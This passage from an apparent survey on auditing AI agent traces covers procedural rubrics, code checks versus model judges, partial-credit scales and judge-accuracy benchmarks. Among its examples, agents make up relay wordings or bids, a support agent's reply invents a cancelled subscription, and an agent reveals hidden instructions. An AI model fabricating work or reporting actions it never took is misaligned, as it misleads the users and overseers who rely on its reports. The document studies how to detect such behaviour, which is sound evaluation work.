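- Control path: the run took the prescribed branches, handled errors as prescribed and ended where it should.

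The trace score is the average of the five criteria. It makes up half of the main accuracy figure, and the other half depends on whether the run made the right changes to the data. A run with one harmless extra lookup fails selection, order and execution, and may also fail the control path. If everything else is right, it scores at most 0.4 on the trace and 0.7 overall.

For a single auction, the three degrees of strictness give different verdicts:

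| What the program does | No announcement before each bid | Reference order, extra calls allowed | Exact reference sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks bidders 1, 2 and 3, then announces | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Asks bidders 3, 1 and 2, then announces | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Asks bidder 2 again after a reply with no number | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Stops after the first bid | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Announces before asking bidder 3 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

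Liu and colleagues defend the strict version because a company's procedure is part of the task. For example, an approval may have to come before a payment, and the task descriptions keep such requirements. This is a good reason to check that the approval came first, but a weaker one to fail an agent for looking something up twice. The published averages do not separate these two kinds of failure. The measurement also has some error. When the researchers replayed the reference calls in their scoring simulator, 97.2% of the replays passed on tool order, although all of them should have.

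Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models without any enforcement. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on overall sequence. They suspect that many such violations come from shortcuts, such as issuing calls together when the procedure makes them one after another. A shortcut like this matters only if the later call needed the earlier result, and rules copied from a single correct run do not record whether it did.

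For the relay, a check for an exact sequence of names would require eight self-calls in a row. It would pass the faulty program that sends the opening sentence to every relay, and it would fail a program that recovers from an error at the fifth relay, because the recovery adds calls. Comparing arguments with a reference run would not help either, because the wording of the replies changes from run to run. The code has to compare each prompt with the previous reply in the same run.

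The control-path component is a more useful guide to auditing programs. One trace shows only the path the program took on that run, so Liu and colleagues choose conditions that make the reference workflow take both sides of each branch, repeat loops zero, one or several times, and encounter injected tool failures. An auditor could similarly check whether a relay program handles failed calls properly by rerunning the saved program with a relay that returns nothing.

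Code can also apply some rules while the agent is still working. It can check the auction rule during the run because an early announcement breaks that rule whatever happens next. But it can't tell whether the program has failed to announce a winner until the run ends. When Elkoussy and Perez blocked calls that broke a rule and sent the agent a warning, five of the seven models followed the procedures better and two did slightly worse. Blocking calls this way is useful in a product, but it would interfere with O'Connor's measurement because the traces would no longer show what GPT-5.4 does unaided.

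### A model for the events, code for their order

A checker can identify many events from tool names, but a list of calls doesn't show whether the host in twenty questions answered truthfully, or whether an agent warned a customer before charging a card. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) use a model to label each step with the statements that are true at that point, and a formal checker to apply the temporal rule to the labels.

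After each event, the checker rewrites the rule as whatever the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. In the auction trace above, it begins with a condition for each of the three bidders. The first two bids settle the conditions for bidders 1 and 2, which leaves "no announcement until bid 3". The announcement at position 2 makes that condition false, and no later event can change that. If the labels are correct, any verdict of "satisfied" or "violated" is provably correct. In rare cases, the checker leaves a rule undecided even though the events have already settled it.

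Alamdari and colleagues tested this on logs of agents that delivered packages by truck, cooked meals in a text game and did school science experiments in a simulated laboratory. The agents sometimes broke rules about the order of events. Some models judged the logs directly, with the rules in plain English, while others only labelled events for the checker. Small models that labelled events for the checker did as well as or better than frontier models that judged the logs directly. Giving the judges the correct labels for every step did not reliably improve their results, which suggests that they had more trouble reasoning about order than recognising events.

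A further experiment tested that reasoning directly. The researchers generated traces of random events, such as a red oval beside a deer, and asked models whether one event occurred and another followed it later. Half the traces met the condition, so guessing would score 50%. The two events were 1 to 1,000 steps apart. Smaller models became less accurate at a distance of about 10 and eventually scored close to 50%. Frontier models handled the simple rule at every distance, but with a more complex rule they also got worse as the distance grew. Accuracy also fell when the models had to judge more rules at once, up to 20, or when each step described more objects.

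The comparison on the agent logs favours the checker because the reference labels came from the same checker, supplied with perfect event labels. For two of the three settings, the researchers had translated the English rules into logic by hand. A judge that interpreted the English differently, even reasonably, would lose points, whereas the checker could go wrong only if its event labels were wrong. The frontier judges were also from the generation of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now old, and the models had no tools in the test with random events. A current auditor that can run code could write its own small checker.

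In a relay trace, the events that matter are usually a few steps apart, so the distance between them is unlikely to explain any mistakes GPT-5.5 made there. That distance could matter a great deal in a coding run with hundreds of calls.

### Code and model on the same 120 tasks

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared code checks with a model judge. Its benchmark has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, each with code that inspects the application's state after the agent finishes. People judged the agents' runs on 120 of the tasks. The code checks matched the human verdict on 113 of those and the model judge matched it on 95, although both used the same checklists.

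The judge picked out promising steps from the agent's log and looked at the screenshots, while the code read files and settings. In one example, an agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two neighbouring spreadsheet cells but typed both words into the first. This looks right on a screenshot with thin grid lines, but code that reads the workbook finds an empty cell. In command-line work, the decisive error message may have scrolled off the screen. A model with access to the workbook would probably have noticed the empty cell too, so the gap of 18 tasks is better evidence for giving the grader a complete record than for preferring code to models.

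The choice of tasks also favored checking by code. Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks with at least one criterion that code could not reliably check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly joins two boxes. The checks cover the agent's results, not how it worked.

Repairs raised the code's agreement with people from 85.2% to 94.1% on the same 120 tasks. To find the faults, the researchers ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared the code's verdicts with a model's. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the code was wrong on 76 of these. An automatic repair procedure fixed 68. In one case, an agent had correctly tagged three photographs, but the code looked for the tags in the wrong database file. The query failed, and the checker recorded four criteria as unmet. A checker should report its own errors as "could not check" so that they aren't counted as failures by the agent.

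### Rules that reject valid work

Even a rule without bugs can reject good work if its author did not think of all the ways to do the job. In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts reviewed 1,302 runs by web agents, and the benchmarks' own rules recorded fewer successes than the experts did. Rules about procedure have the same problem. In the trajectory-judge project, a rule that required a particular sequence of steps caught all 50 planted faults but also flagged 27 of 47 acceptable runs.

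Khan and Kumar K S describe how they corrected such rules. They wanted to know how often a coding agent hands work back without checking it after the last edit. They used rules to look for a check, such as a test or a build, in 893 stretches of work in which an agent had edited code. To audit the rules, the first author drew 30 of the stretches marked "unverified" and read the actions after the last edit. The first version of the rules had marked 20 of the 30 correctly.

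| Version | Main change | Marked "unverified" | Correct in a sample of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 42.1% | 20 |
| 2 | Accepts builds, trial imports and scripts with "test" in their names | 27.4% | Not audited |
| 3 | No longer accepts deploying or copying files | 27.4% | 22 |
| 4 | Accepts requests to a local server, checks in a browser, packaging and running an edited script | 25.1% | 25 |

The early rules missed so many checks because the agents rarely used formal tests, which made up only 4.5% of the checks that the final rules found. Far more often, the agent ran the program it had changed or looked at the page in a browser. The human auditor also overlooked informal checks at first, and didn't count trial imports or improvised test scripts. The rules also produced false positives. Even the fourth version counted one command as a run of the edited script when it only copied a file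 to another machine.

After correcting for the remaining errors in both directions, Khan and Kumar K S estimate that 23.4% of the stretches ended unverified, with a 95% confidence interval of 17.1% to 35.7%. The auditor had helped to write the rules, and the samples of 30 are small, so chance could explain some of the rise from 20 to 25. But the fall from 42.1% to 25.1% does not depend on sampling, because each version of the rules ran on all 893 stretches. The agents' behaviour was the same throughout, so more than a third of the original figure came from how the first rules defined a check.

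### Dividing up the relay rubric

Most of the relay criteria concern exact text and counts, which code can check. Some also have a part that a person or a model needs to read.

| Criterion | What code can do | What needs a reader |
|---|---|---|
| Eight self-calls supply the wordings, one each | Match each wording in the report to a call, and ignore abandoned attempts | Nothing |
| Each relay is a new self-call | Check the function used and whether the prompt opens with the main program's text | Nothing |
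| No prompt contains an earlier wording | Search for exact copies | Paraphrases, summaries and hints |
| Each message matches the previous reply | Compare the text | Nothing |
| One loop makes all eight calls | Recognise the usual loop commands | Recursion and other unusual structures |
| The agent writes no wording itself | Find any wording that appears in the agent's code before a relay returns it | Prompts that all but dictate the reply |
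| The program uses no concurrent-agent features | Search the parsed code for a list of function names | Nothing |
| Every wording in the report matches its relay's reply | Compare the text | Nothing |
| Each reply preserves the meaning (separate verdict on the players) | Nothing | All of it |

Code can check five of the eight criteria for the program, including the one that the faulty relay breaks. Comparing text still needs some care, because a relay may return its message unchanged. The latest wording is then also an earlier one, and a simple search for earlier wordings will wrongly report a leak. The program may also change line breaks and quotation marks when it inserts a reply into the next prompt, so the code should standardise them before comparing.

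For the other three criteria, a match is conclusive but the absence of a match is not. If the fifth prompt contains an exact copy of the second wording, and the code has ruled out an unchanged reply, the program fails the criterion. If the code finds no copy, the fifth relay may still have received a summary of the earlier messages, so the prompts go to the reader. For the loop criterion, a match means the program passes. A standard loop that issues all eight calls is enough, and the reader sees only programs in which the code did not find one.

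The pilot should also test the checker. The checker must fail the relay that always sends the opening sentence. It should send a relay written as a recursive function to the reader, and pass one that repeats a failed call. A person should also read every pilot trace that the code fails, because Khan and Kumar K S found most of the mistakes in their rules in traces the code had failed.

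## Full, approximate and failed passes

After code and a reader have checked every criterion, the grader combines the results into a verdict on the whole trace. A trace that meets every required criterion gets a full pass. Graders often give all traces that fall slightly short the same label, such as "approximate" or "partial". That label can mean that the program departed from the intended pattern, that the program followed the pattern but the players' errors or rule-breaking disturbed it, or that the grader couldn't tell what happened.

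| What the trace shows | Does the program follow the pattern? | Did the run go smoothly? | Can the grader tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One relay runs before the loop | Not entirely | Yes | Yes |
| The sixth relay changes "five" to "six" | Yes | No, a player broke a rule | Yes |
| The guesser calls the host by a wrong name, then corrects itself | Yes | No, but the guesser recovered | Yes |
| The log keeps only the first 200 characters of each prompt | No visible departure | Yes | No |

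A grader could reasonably call all four traces "approximate". But the careless relay and the confused guesser don't count against the program, and the early relay counts against it only if the rubric is strict about the loop. The truncated log isn't evidence against the agent, and the only remedy is a better log.

The reason a pass was approximate also affects the count. Suppose an audit reports four approximate passes in eight runs without giving reasons. If all four programs departed from the intended pattern, a strict reader can subtract them. If the players caused the problems, a reader who cares only about the programs can keep them. If the grader was unsure, anywhere from zero to four of them could be real passes, and choosing a stricter or looser standard won't determine how many.

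Some graders already have a separate answer for uncertainty. In the benchmark runs that *Autorubric* reports, the model judge can answer SKIP when it can't assess a criterion. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked people whether each of 100 test cases was valid, and let them answer "agree", "disagree" or "insufficient information". Both annotators chose "insufficient information" for the same case only once. An option that graders use so rarely leaves few cases without a verdict, and it keeps their doubts out of the agent's score.

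### The concurrent games

For the second set of orchestration games, O'Connor used a scale with a middle level. In the first set, the program made self-calls and waited for the replies. In the second, it had to start helper agents that ran in parallel and exchanged messages.

The prompts changed too. In the auction, the agent had to start exactly three bidder agents with given names, collect a bid from each by message and announce the winner. It was not allowed to invent bids, and the bidders were not allowed to communicate with each other. The telephone game shrank from eight relays to three, with the message passing from agent to agent and back to the start. In twenty questions, a single guesser played the whole game instead of a new one for each turn. GPT-5.4 and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol each played every game eight times at medium reasoning effort.

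GPT-5.6 Sol scored all 48 runs, including its own. A run earned full credit if the orchestration was correct, Spell reported no errors and every participant followed the rules. It earned partial credit if the orchestration was valid and the agents completed it after recovering from errors, or even though a participant deviated from the rules. All other runs got no credit.

| Model | Game | Full | Partial | None |
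|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Auction | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Telephone | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Twenty questions | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Total | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Auction | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Telephone | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Twenty questions | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Total | 9 | 13 | 2 |

The success rate depends heavily on what happens to the middle column:

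| Rule | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count full credit only | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 9 of 24 (37.5%) | 25 points |
| Count full or partial credit | 9 of 24 (37.5%) | 22 of 24 (91.7%) | 54 points |
| Count partial credit as half | 6 of 24 (25%) | 15.5 of 24 (65%) | 40 points |

GPT-5.6 Sol leads under every scoring rule. However, its success rate when only full passes count is 37.5%, the same as GPT-5.4's when approximate passes also count. If two papers had each reported one of these figures, the models would have looked equally good. O'Connor counts partial credit in the main text and writes that GPT-5.6 Sol "succeeded on 22/24 trials", although 13 of those trials involved errors or rule-breaking. The scoring rule also affects which game looks hard. GPT-5.6 Sol earned full credit in three of eight trials in each of the three games, so the telephone game looks like its weakest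 only when partial credit counts.

The 13 partial results mostly involved malformed messages from helper agents, wrong agent names or messages that replaced one another. One example is the guesser that used a wrong name for its host, an error the host didn't cause. If most of the 13 runs were like this, nine in 24 greatly understates how often the model wrote a sound orchestration program, though it may be a fair estimate of how often the whole group of agents runs cleanly. O'Connor's definition of partial credit covers both recovered errors and participants' deviations, and the published totals don't separate them, so a reader can't recount the results for the program alone.

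An unevenly enforced time limit also weakens the comparison. O'Connor meant to stop every run after 900 seconds, and the limit ended eight of GPT-5.4's runs. One of these had already completed a valid relay and received partial credit. Stopping late is neither a recovered error nor a participant's deviation, so unless something else went wrong in that run, "partial" was used in yet another sense. The other seven make up almost half of GPT-5.4's failures. The limit did not work in GPT-5.6 Sol's first 12 runs, one of which ran for 2,226 seconds before failing.

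If all seven stopped runs had succeeded with more time, GPT-5.4 would have 16 valid runs, still six fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol. It would have ten runs with full credit, one more than GPT-5.6 Sol. It is unlikely that all seven would have succeeded, because GPT-5.4's failures included a deadlock and unsuccessful recovery attempts, which more time would not have fixed. Still, O'Connor gives no running times for the other early GPT-5.6 Sol runs, and some of its successes may have taken longer than GPT-5.4 was allowed.

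The verdict depends heavily on how the pattern is defined. For example, some of GPT-5.4's programs obtained bids through self-calls instead of collecting them from the bidder agents, and O'Connor counts these bids as fabricated. In the first auction, however, the prompt required the program to ask each bidder through a self-call.

### Two programs that make the same calls

The trace with the setup relay raises a similar problem. A program of that kind might look like this:

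```
message = fresh_call("reword, keep the meaning", opening)
add message to the report
for k = 2 to 8:
    message = fresh_call("reword, keep the meaning", message)
    add message to the report
```

One program makes eight fresh calls, and each one receives the wording that the previous one returned. The clean program, which loops from 1 to 8, can produce exactly the same sequence of calls. A checker that works only from the list of calls would have to give both programs the same verdict. A grader who reads the code can see that the first program has only seven relays in its loop.

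This program deserves a full pass if the intended pattern is a matter of behaviour, but fails one criterion if it is a matter of code. O'Connor's prompt includes the instruction to "write a deterministic game loop over relay numbers 1 through 8", which is a requirement about code. The telephone prompt in the concurrent games requires only that the message travel through three agents and come back. The runs that got full credit there set up a chain in which each agent passed the message directly to the next, so they needed no loop. The two telephone games therefore differ in whether the pattern is a matter of code or behaviour, as well as in the number of relays.

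O'Connor's own theory puts more weight on behaviour. It treats one agentic machine as a copy of another if the copy gives the model the same prompts and moves to the corresponding next state for every possible completion. The two relay programs could be equivalent in this sense, but a single trace can't establish this because it contains only one set of replies. For example, the program might handle a failed setup call differently from a failed call inside the loop.

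When the agent wrote the loop also matters. It may have written the setup call and the loop together, as above, or it may have run the first relay, looked at the reply and written the loop on its next turn. The eight relay calls would be the same, but in the second case the agent would have had an extra turn between relays 1 and 2, which the relay rubric's sense of "deterministic" rules out. O'Connor says only that the setup relay ran outside the loop.

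The choice of definition depends on the purpose of the audit. A developer who wants to reuse the program with 20 relays needs to look at the code, while someone who wants a chain of independent rewordings needs to look only at the calls. The relay rubric has separate criteria for the code and the calls, so readers with different purposes can use the same audit.

### Scoring the distance from a pattern

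A number for how far a trace departs from the pattern could replace the label "approximate". Process mining, a field that compares records of business processes with models of how they should run, has a standard way to compute one. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes this method as the state of the art for such comparisons.

The method lines up the trace with the permitted sequence of steps that fits it best. A step that appears in both is a synchronous move. An event in the trace with no counterpart in the model is a log move, and a required step missing from the trace is a model move. The usual costs, as *I Will Survive* (2022) gives them, are 0 for a synchronous move and 1 for either kind of mismatch. The alignment with the lowest total cost is the optimal one, and the fitness of the trace is

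```
fitness = 1 − (cost of the optimal alignment) / (cost of the worst alignment)
```

In the worst alignment, nothing matches. Every event in the trace counts as a log move and every required step as a model move.

Suppose the pattern requires eight relay calls, and in one relay the agent writes the new wording itself, which the prompt forbids. The other seven calls match. The missing call is a model move and the agent's own rewriting is a log move, so the optimal alignment has 2 mismatched moves. The worst alignment has 16, made up of eight log moves and eight model moves. The fitness is 1 − 2/16 = 0.875, which looks like a good score even though the agent did something the prompt forbids.

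Other relay traces show how little the number can tell an auditor:

| Trace | Cost / worst cost | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes one wording itself | 2/16 | 0.875 |
| The same, but the log does not record the agent's rewriting | 1/15 | 0.933 |
| Eight good relays and two extra calls to retry failures | 2/18 | 0.889 |
| Every relay receives the opening sentence | 0/16 | 1 |

The forbidden act lowers the score by about as much as two harmless retries, and leaving it out of the log raises the score. The broken relay gets a perfect score, as it would from any check that compares only the names of calls.

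Raising the penalty for forbidden events has a limited effect. If the agent's own rewriting has a penalty of *c*, the fitness is 14/(15 + *c*), because the worst alignment includes the same penalty. That penalty would have to be 13 times the penalty for an ordinary mismatch to bring the score down to 0.5. It is simpler to make the prohibition a required criterion that no score can outweigh. AgentPex does something similar by capping its overall score at the lowest score from a critical evaluator.

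Fitness can be averaged over many traces in different ways. The taxonomy takes a weighted average of the individual traces' scores. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) divides the total alignment cost for all traces by the total worst-case cost, which gives longer traces more weight. For an audit, the alignment itself is more useful than either average because it lists the missing and inserted steps.

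### Scales in use

Agent benchmarks record results between success and failure in several ways. *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang et al., 2026) gives partial credit for a task but not for an individual criterion. It has 184 tasks on a simulated personal computer, each with 3 to 13 weighted criteria that a model judge marks as a success or a failure. The rubric score is the weighted share of criteria that the agent met, averaged over tasks. The perfect rate is the share of tasks in which the agent met every criterion.

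| Model | Rubric score | Perfect rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81.8 | 55.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.4 | 39.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.1 | 29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 48.8 | 19.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 42.5 | 7.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 7.0 | 2.7 |

Both columns come from the same yes-or-no judgements, but the gap between the models looks quite different in each. Opus has about twice the rubric score of the larger Qwen model and more than seven times its perfect rate. A company that can use half-finished work might care about the rubric score, but only the perfect rate matters if somebody has to redo every incomplete task.

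Opus's rubric score of 82 is an average of partial credit, which also doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. The average task has 6.5 criteria. If Opus had met each one independently with a probability of 0.818, it would have completed only about 27% of tasks perfectly (0.818 to the power of 6.5). It completed 55%, so its failures must be concentrated in some of the tasks, and 82% isn't its typical result. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol's 65% in the concurrent games could come from many slightly flawed runs or from a mixture of perfect and useless ones.

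Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, use named categories and no middle score. They compared plans that models wrote for 104 web tasks with plans derived from human annotations. For each step in the human plan, the grader follows a short decision tree:

1. If exactly one step in the model's plan corresponds to it, it is a perfect match.
2. If the model's plan covers only part of it, it is a partial match.
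3. If the model's plan splits it into several smaller steps, it is decomposed.
4. Otherwise, it is missing.

A second tree identifies steps in the model's plan that correspond to nothing in the human one.

When GPT-5 nano wrote its plans in ordinary English, 60.6% of the human steps had a perfect match, 5.7% had a partial match, 29.5% were decomposed into several steps and 4.2% were missing. A single "approximate" category would have covered 35% of the steps, even though the model had split more than four-fifths of those rather than leaving part of them out. Splitting was often an improvement, since about two-thirds of the splits turned a step the agent could not execute into steps it could. In the relay, the same distinction would separate a program that makes two calls to produce one wording from a program that skips the wording.

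The definitions of the categories are stronger than the evidence that the grader applied them correctly. GPT-5 nano both wrote the plans and labelled the steps. Aghzal and colleagues compared its judgements with their own on two other tasks and found agreement in 82% and 86% of 50 examples, but they report no such check for the match categories.

A third approach is to define every level of a short scale. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, study which values an agent favours when two of them conflict. A model judge scores each rubric item 0, 1 or 2, and each score has its own description of observable behaviour. The score for a value is

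```
score = R × (sum of weight × item score) / (2 × sum of weights)
```

where *R* sets the range of the scale. Someone could write a relay item in the same way: 2 if one loop makes all eight calls, 1 if a loop makes some of them and separate code the rest, and 0 if there is no loop. The setup relay would get a 1, and graders would have little to argue about.

A middle level makes sense for values because an agent can favour a value more or less strongly, and Dong and colleagues don't need to declare a pass. A total is harder to interpret in an audit of procedure. An agent that scores 1 on every item gets the same total as one that scores 2 on items that carry half the weight and 0 on the rest, but the second agent may have left out something essential.

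Min and colleagues had more trouble with the score levels in TraceDance, which cuts off records of real agent sessions just before the agent did something undesirable and has other models write the next turn. A model writes a rubric with scores from 0 to 5 for each kind of behaviour. Three model judges apply it, and a response passes if their average score is at least 4. Human reviewers rated the rubrics 4.75 out of 5 on average, but they flagged unclear boundaries between adjacent scores 21 times, compared with five times each for ambiguous wording and a mismatch with the behaviour. Four times, they found a score that no response could reach.

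A pass mark on such a scale is partly arbitrary. In tests where the model should have checked something before going on, the average pass rate was 8.1%. It would have been 14.2% with a pass mark of 3.5, and 26.8% with a pass mark of 3. The four groups of tests ranked in the same order throughout, so the choice of pass mark matters much less for comparing kinds of behaviour than for estimating how often models behave well.

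The failures also differed in kind. Min and colleagues classified 38.1% of the failed responses as showing the undesirable behaviour. Another 57% avoided it but didn't handle the situation well enough to pass, and the rest were unclear. Someone who took a 27% pass rate to mean that models misbehaved 73% of the time would greatly overestimate how often they misbehaved.

### Two levels or more

The main argument for binary criteria is that graders agree more when they have fewer answers to choose from. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; a different Sharma from the first author of the AgentPex paper) tested this on reports by research agents, using 2,593 criteria that experts wrote for 101 research tasks. It compared model judges' verdicts with people's on a binary scale and on a three-level scale that allowed partial credit, and measured agreement by macro F1. For each verdict,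 F1 combines the share of the judge's uses of it that matched the human verdict with the share of the human uses that the judge matched. Macro F1 is the plain average of these scores over the verdicts, and 1 is perfect agreement. It was about 0.72 to 0.76 for binary grading and about 0.53 to 0.57 for three levels.

Some of that gap comes from the number of levels. If all verdicts are equally common, random guessing scores about 0.5 with two levels and 0.33 with three. *DRBench Pro* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. Its three judges graded 3,695 rubric items as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. The researchers then merged the lower two levels in both the judges' verdicts and the human labels, and recalculated agreement.

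| Judge | Three levels | The same verdicts merged into two |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.806 | 0.893 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.718 | 0.840 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.630 | 0.865 |

All of the improvement came from ignoring disagreements between "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied" in the judges' existing verdicts. DeepSeek went from last place to second, so it had probably confused mainly those two levels and was fairly good at recognising full satisfaction. The improvement is a sound reason to report two levels if only full satisfaction counts, but it is weak evidence that judges are more accurate when given only two options.

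The human annotators of TraceDance show the same effect. Two annotators gave a response the same score 46.4% of the time and agreed on whether it passed 81% of the time. But they passed only one response in six, and two graders who did that at random would agree 72% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement on passing (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.31, where 1 is perfect.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 on six text benchmarks and found that people and models agreed most on 0–5. All three scales allowed fractional scores, so the difference came from the range of numbers, not the number of available answers. The study supports a short range over a long one if a grader has to give a score, but it had no binary scale, so it doesn't show whether an auditor should ask for a score at all.

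A pass on eight binary criteria is easier to interpret than a score of 0.875, because a reader knows the trace met every stated condition. The number of unmet criteria still gives some idea of how close a failed trace came. Borderline cases remain, though, and a grader forced to choose may accept partial evidence as fulfilment. Requiring a trace to meet every criterion also compounds the grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly failed 5% of the criteria a trace had met, and its mistakes were independent, only about 66% of flawless traces would pass all eight.

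A strict pass rate discards information that a developer needs to improve an agent, because it counts a run with one misaddressed message the same as a run that never started a bidder. Supporters of graded verdicts can fairly object to this, but a developer learns more from a label for the cause than from half a point. The label "Guesser used a wrong name, recovered on the first attempt" identifies something to fix, whereas a score of 0.5 could also mean that the program left out a bidder.

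Sharma, Zhang and colleagues allow some gradation without a verdict between pass and fail by marking each criterion as mandatory or optional. A response must meet the mandatory criteria to be adequate, and the optional ones distinguish good responses from merely adequate ones. In the relay, passing on the previous wording would be mandatory, while completing the run without having to recover from errors could be optional.

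Criteria that seem to need a graded scale can often be split into separate checks. For example, a grader can judge whether a relay preserves the meaning of its message by checking each fact in the message. O'Connor's opening sentence contains only three: the museum closes, it closes at five, and the reason is an approaching winter storm. The grader must also check that the relay adds nothing new. Otherwise, a relay saying that the museum closes *early*, at five, would pass.

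## How accurately a model reads a trace, and what a stronger model adds

All these verdicts rely on the auditor reading the trace correctly. The auditor's accuracy depends on the model, how much of the run it receives, and how much it has to check at once.

### What the auditor receives

At a minimum, an auditor has the agent's final report, perhaps with a summary of the run. Some logs also include what each agent wrote, but not the prompts it was answering. A full trace includes both prompts and responses, and some auditors also get the generated code and the files the agent left behind.

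*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested what a judge misses when it sees only the outcome. In a simulated customer-support desk, a script looked up orders and issued refunds without error. A program then changed one step of a correct run and replayed it, which produced 300 runs with a known fault, each paired with a matching run without the fault. One judge read only the customer's request and the final reply, while another read every step and was told to check each one. Both judges were Qwen2.5 14B, a small model that runs on a single workstation.

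Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply unchanged. The reply-only judge flagged 34% to 76% of these runs, depending on the fault, which looks like partial detection. But it received exactly the same text for the clean twins and flagged them just as often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts one rate from the other:

```
paired discrimination = (share of faulty runs flagged) − (share of their clean twins flagged)
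```

A judge that can't tell the two apart scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1.

| Fault | Does the reply change? | Judge that sees only the reply | Judge that checks each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches the order again instead of the refund policy | No | 0 | 1.00 |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product | No | 0 | 1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 0 | 1.00 |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 0 | 1.00 |
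| Stops before acting | Yes | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The four zeros result from the design. Even the strongest model would get them if it saw only the request and the reply. Similarly, an auditor that saw only the final report of O'Connor's relay could not tell that eight wordings were made up.

The last row is more surprising, because seeing the steps hardly helped. One reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although nothing in the trace mentioned a subscription. The step-checking judge checked all six steps and marked the run clean, with a stated confidence of 0.92. It caught one of the four invented promises every time and the other three only once in 42 runs. An auditor that concentrates on procedure may neglect the report, so it helps that code can compare the relay's report with the replies.

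The two judges had different instructions as well as different evidence, so Mohammadi also tried the other combinations. A judge that saw every step but was told to assess only the reply scored 0.69 on the four hidden faults. It caught every improper refund, but only 6 of the 50 runs that fetched the order instead of the policy. Judges that didn't see the steps caught none of these faults, and a judge that saw them caught every fault only when it was also told to assess the steps.

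Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. When Qwen2.5 14B ran the support desk for 60 cases, a rule checker found 13 failures, all early stops. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of these, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops.

Models also read a trace more accurately when it includes the prompts. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and asked models to name the step that made failure inevitable. A model that could search the full trace found the right step in 30% of runs. This fell to 19% when the trace left out the inputs to each step, and to 17% when it also left out the task and system descriptions. Without these inputs, an auditor can't check criteria about separation at all.

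### RuVerBench

Peng and colleagues come closest to measuring what an auditor does with a rubric. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, contains 2,458 instances, each pairing one criterion with a fixed piece of model output and a human verdict on whether the output meets the criterion. The output is a research report in 1,615 instances and a coding agent's trace in the other 843. The reports average 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words), while the traces average 49,400 tokens and run to as many as 180 turns.

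Many of the coding criteria concern the agent's conduct. One is that the agent must not reveal its hidden instructions. In a condensed example, the agent rightly refuses to print a secret key but cites a hidden instruction as the reason. The model judge passes the agent on this criterion because the key stayed secret, even though the agent revealed the instruction.

Two groups of people labelled every instance separately and agreed on 90.4% of them, and the researchers then settled the rest. In the coding half, 698 of the 843 labels are passes, so a judge that passed everything would be right 83% of the time. Peng and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy:

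```
balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of true passes recognised + share of true fails recognised)
```

Passing everything scores 50% on this measure, the same as guessing. The researchers calculate it for each of four categories of criteria and average the results. They tested 18 models, with the closed ones accessed in April and May 2026. These are some of the scores:

| Judge | Research reports | Coding traces | Tools | Rules | Task | Planning |
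|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 | 89.7 | 88.9 | 86.4 | 92.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 | 90.3 | 87.3 | 84.7 | 83.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 | 81.8 | 89.0 | 86.5 | 82.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4 | 83.0 | 72.1 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 89.8 | 74.0 | 64.7 | 70.2 | 77.6 | 83.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 | 59.2 | 69.8 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| Human reference | 94.5 | 90.5 | | | | |

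The last four columns break down the coding score. "Tools" covers the agent's calls and its use of their results, "rules" covers the agent's standing instructions, "task" covers whether it did what the user asked, and "planning" covers how it kept track of progress. Across all the models, tools and rules were the weakest categories. GPT-OSS-20B scored only nine points above guessing on tools, the category most similar to the relay's criteria about what went into each call. The leading models differed in their weakest category, though, with GPT-5.4 doing worst on task criteria and Claude Opus 4.7 on tools.

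The human score of 90.5 is the average of two groups, which scored 94.8 and 86.2. Both had an advantage over the models, because their labels became the reference wherever the two groups agreed. A model that was right when both groups were wrong would lose a point. GPT-5.4 therefore reads these traces about as well as a trained annotator.

Small differences in the table mean little. The planning and tools categories have about 90 criteria each. If failures are equally common in all four categories, each of these two has about 15 failures, and missing one more lowers a judge's score in that column by about three points.

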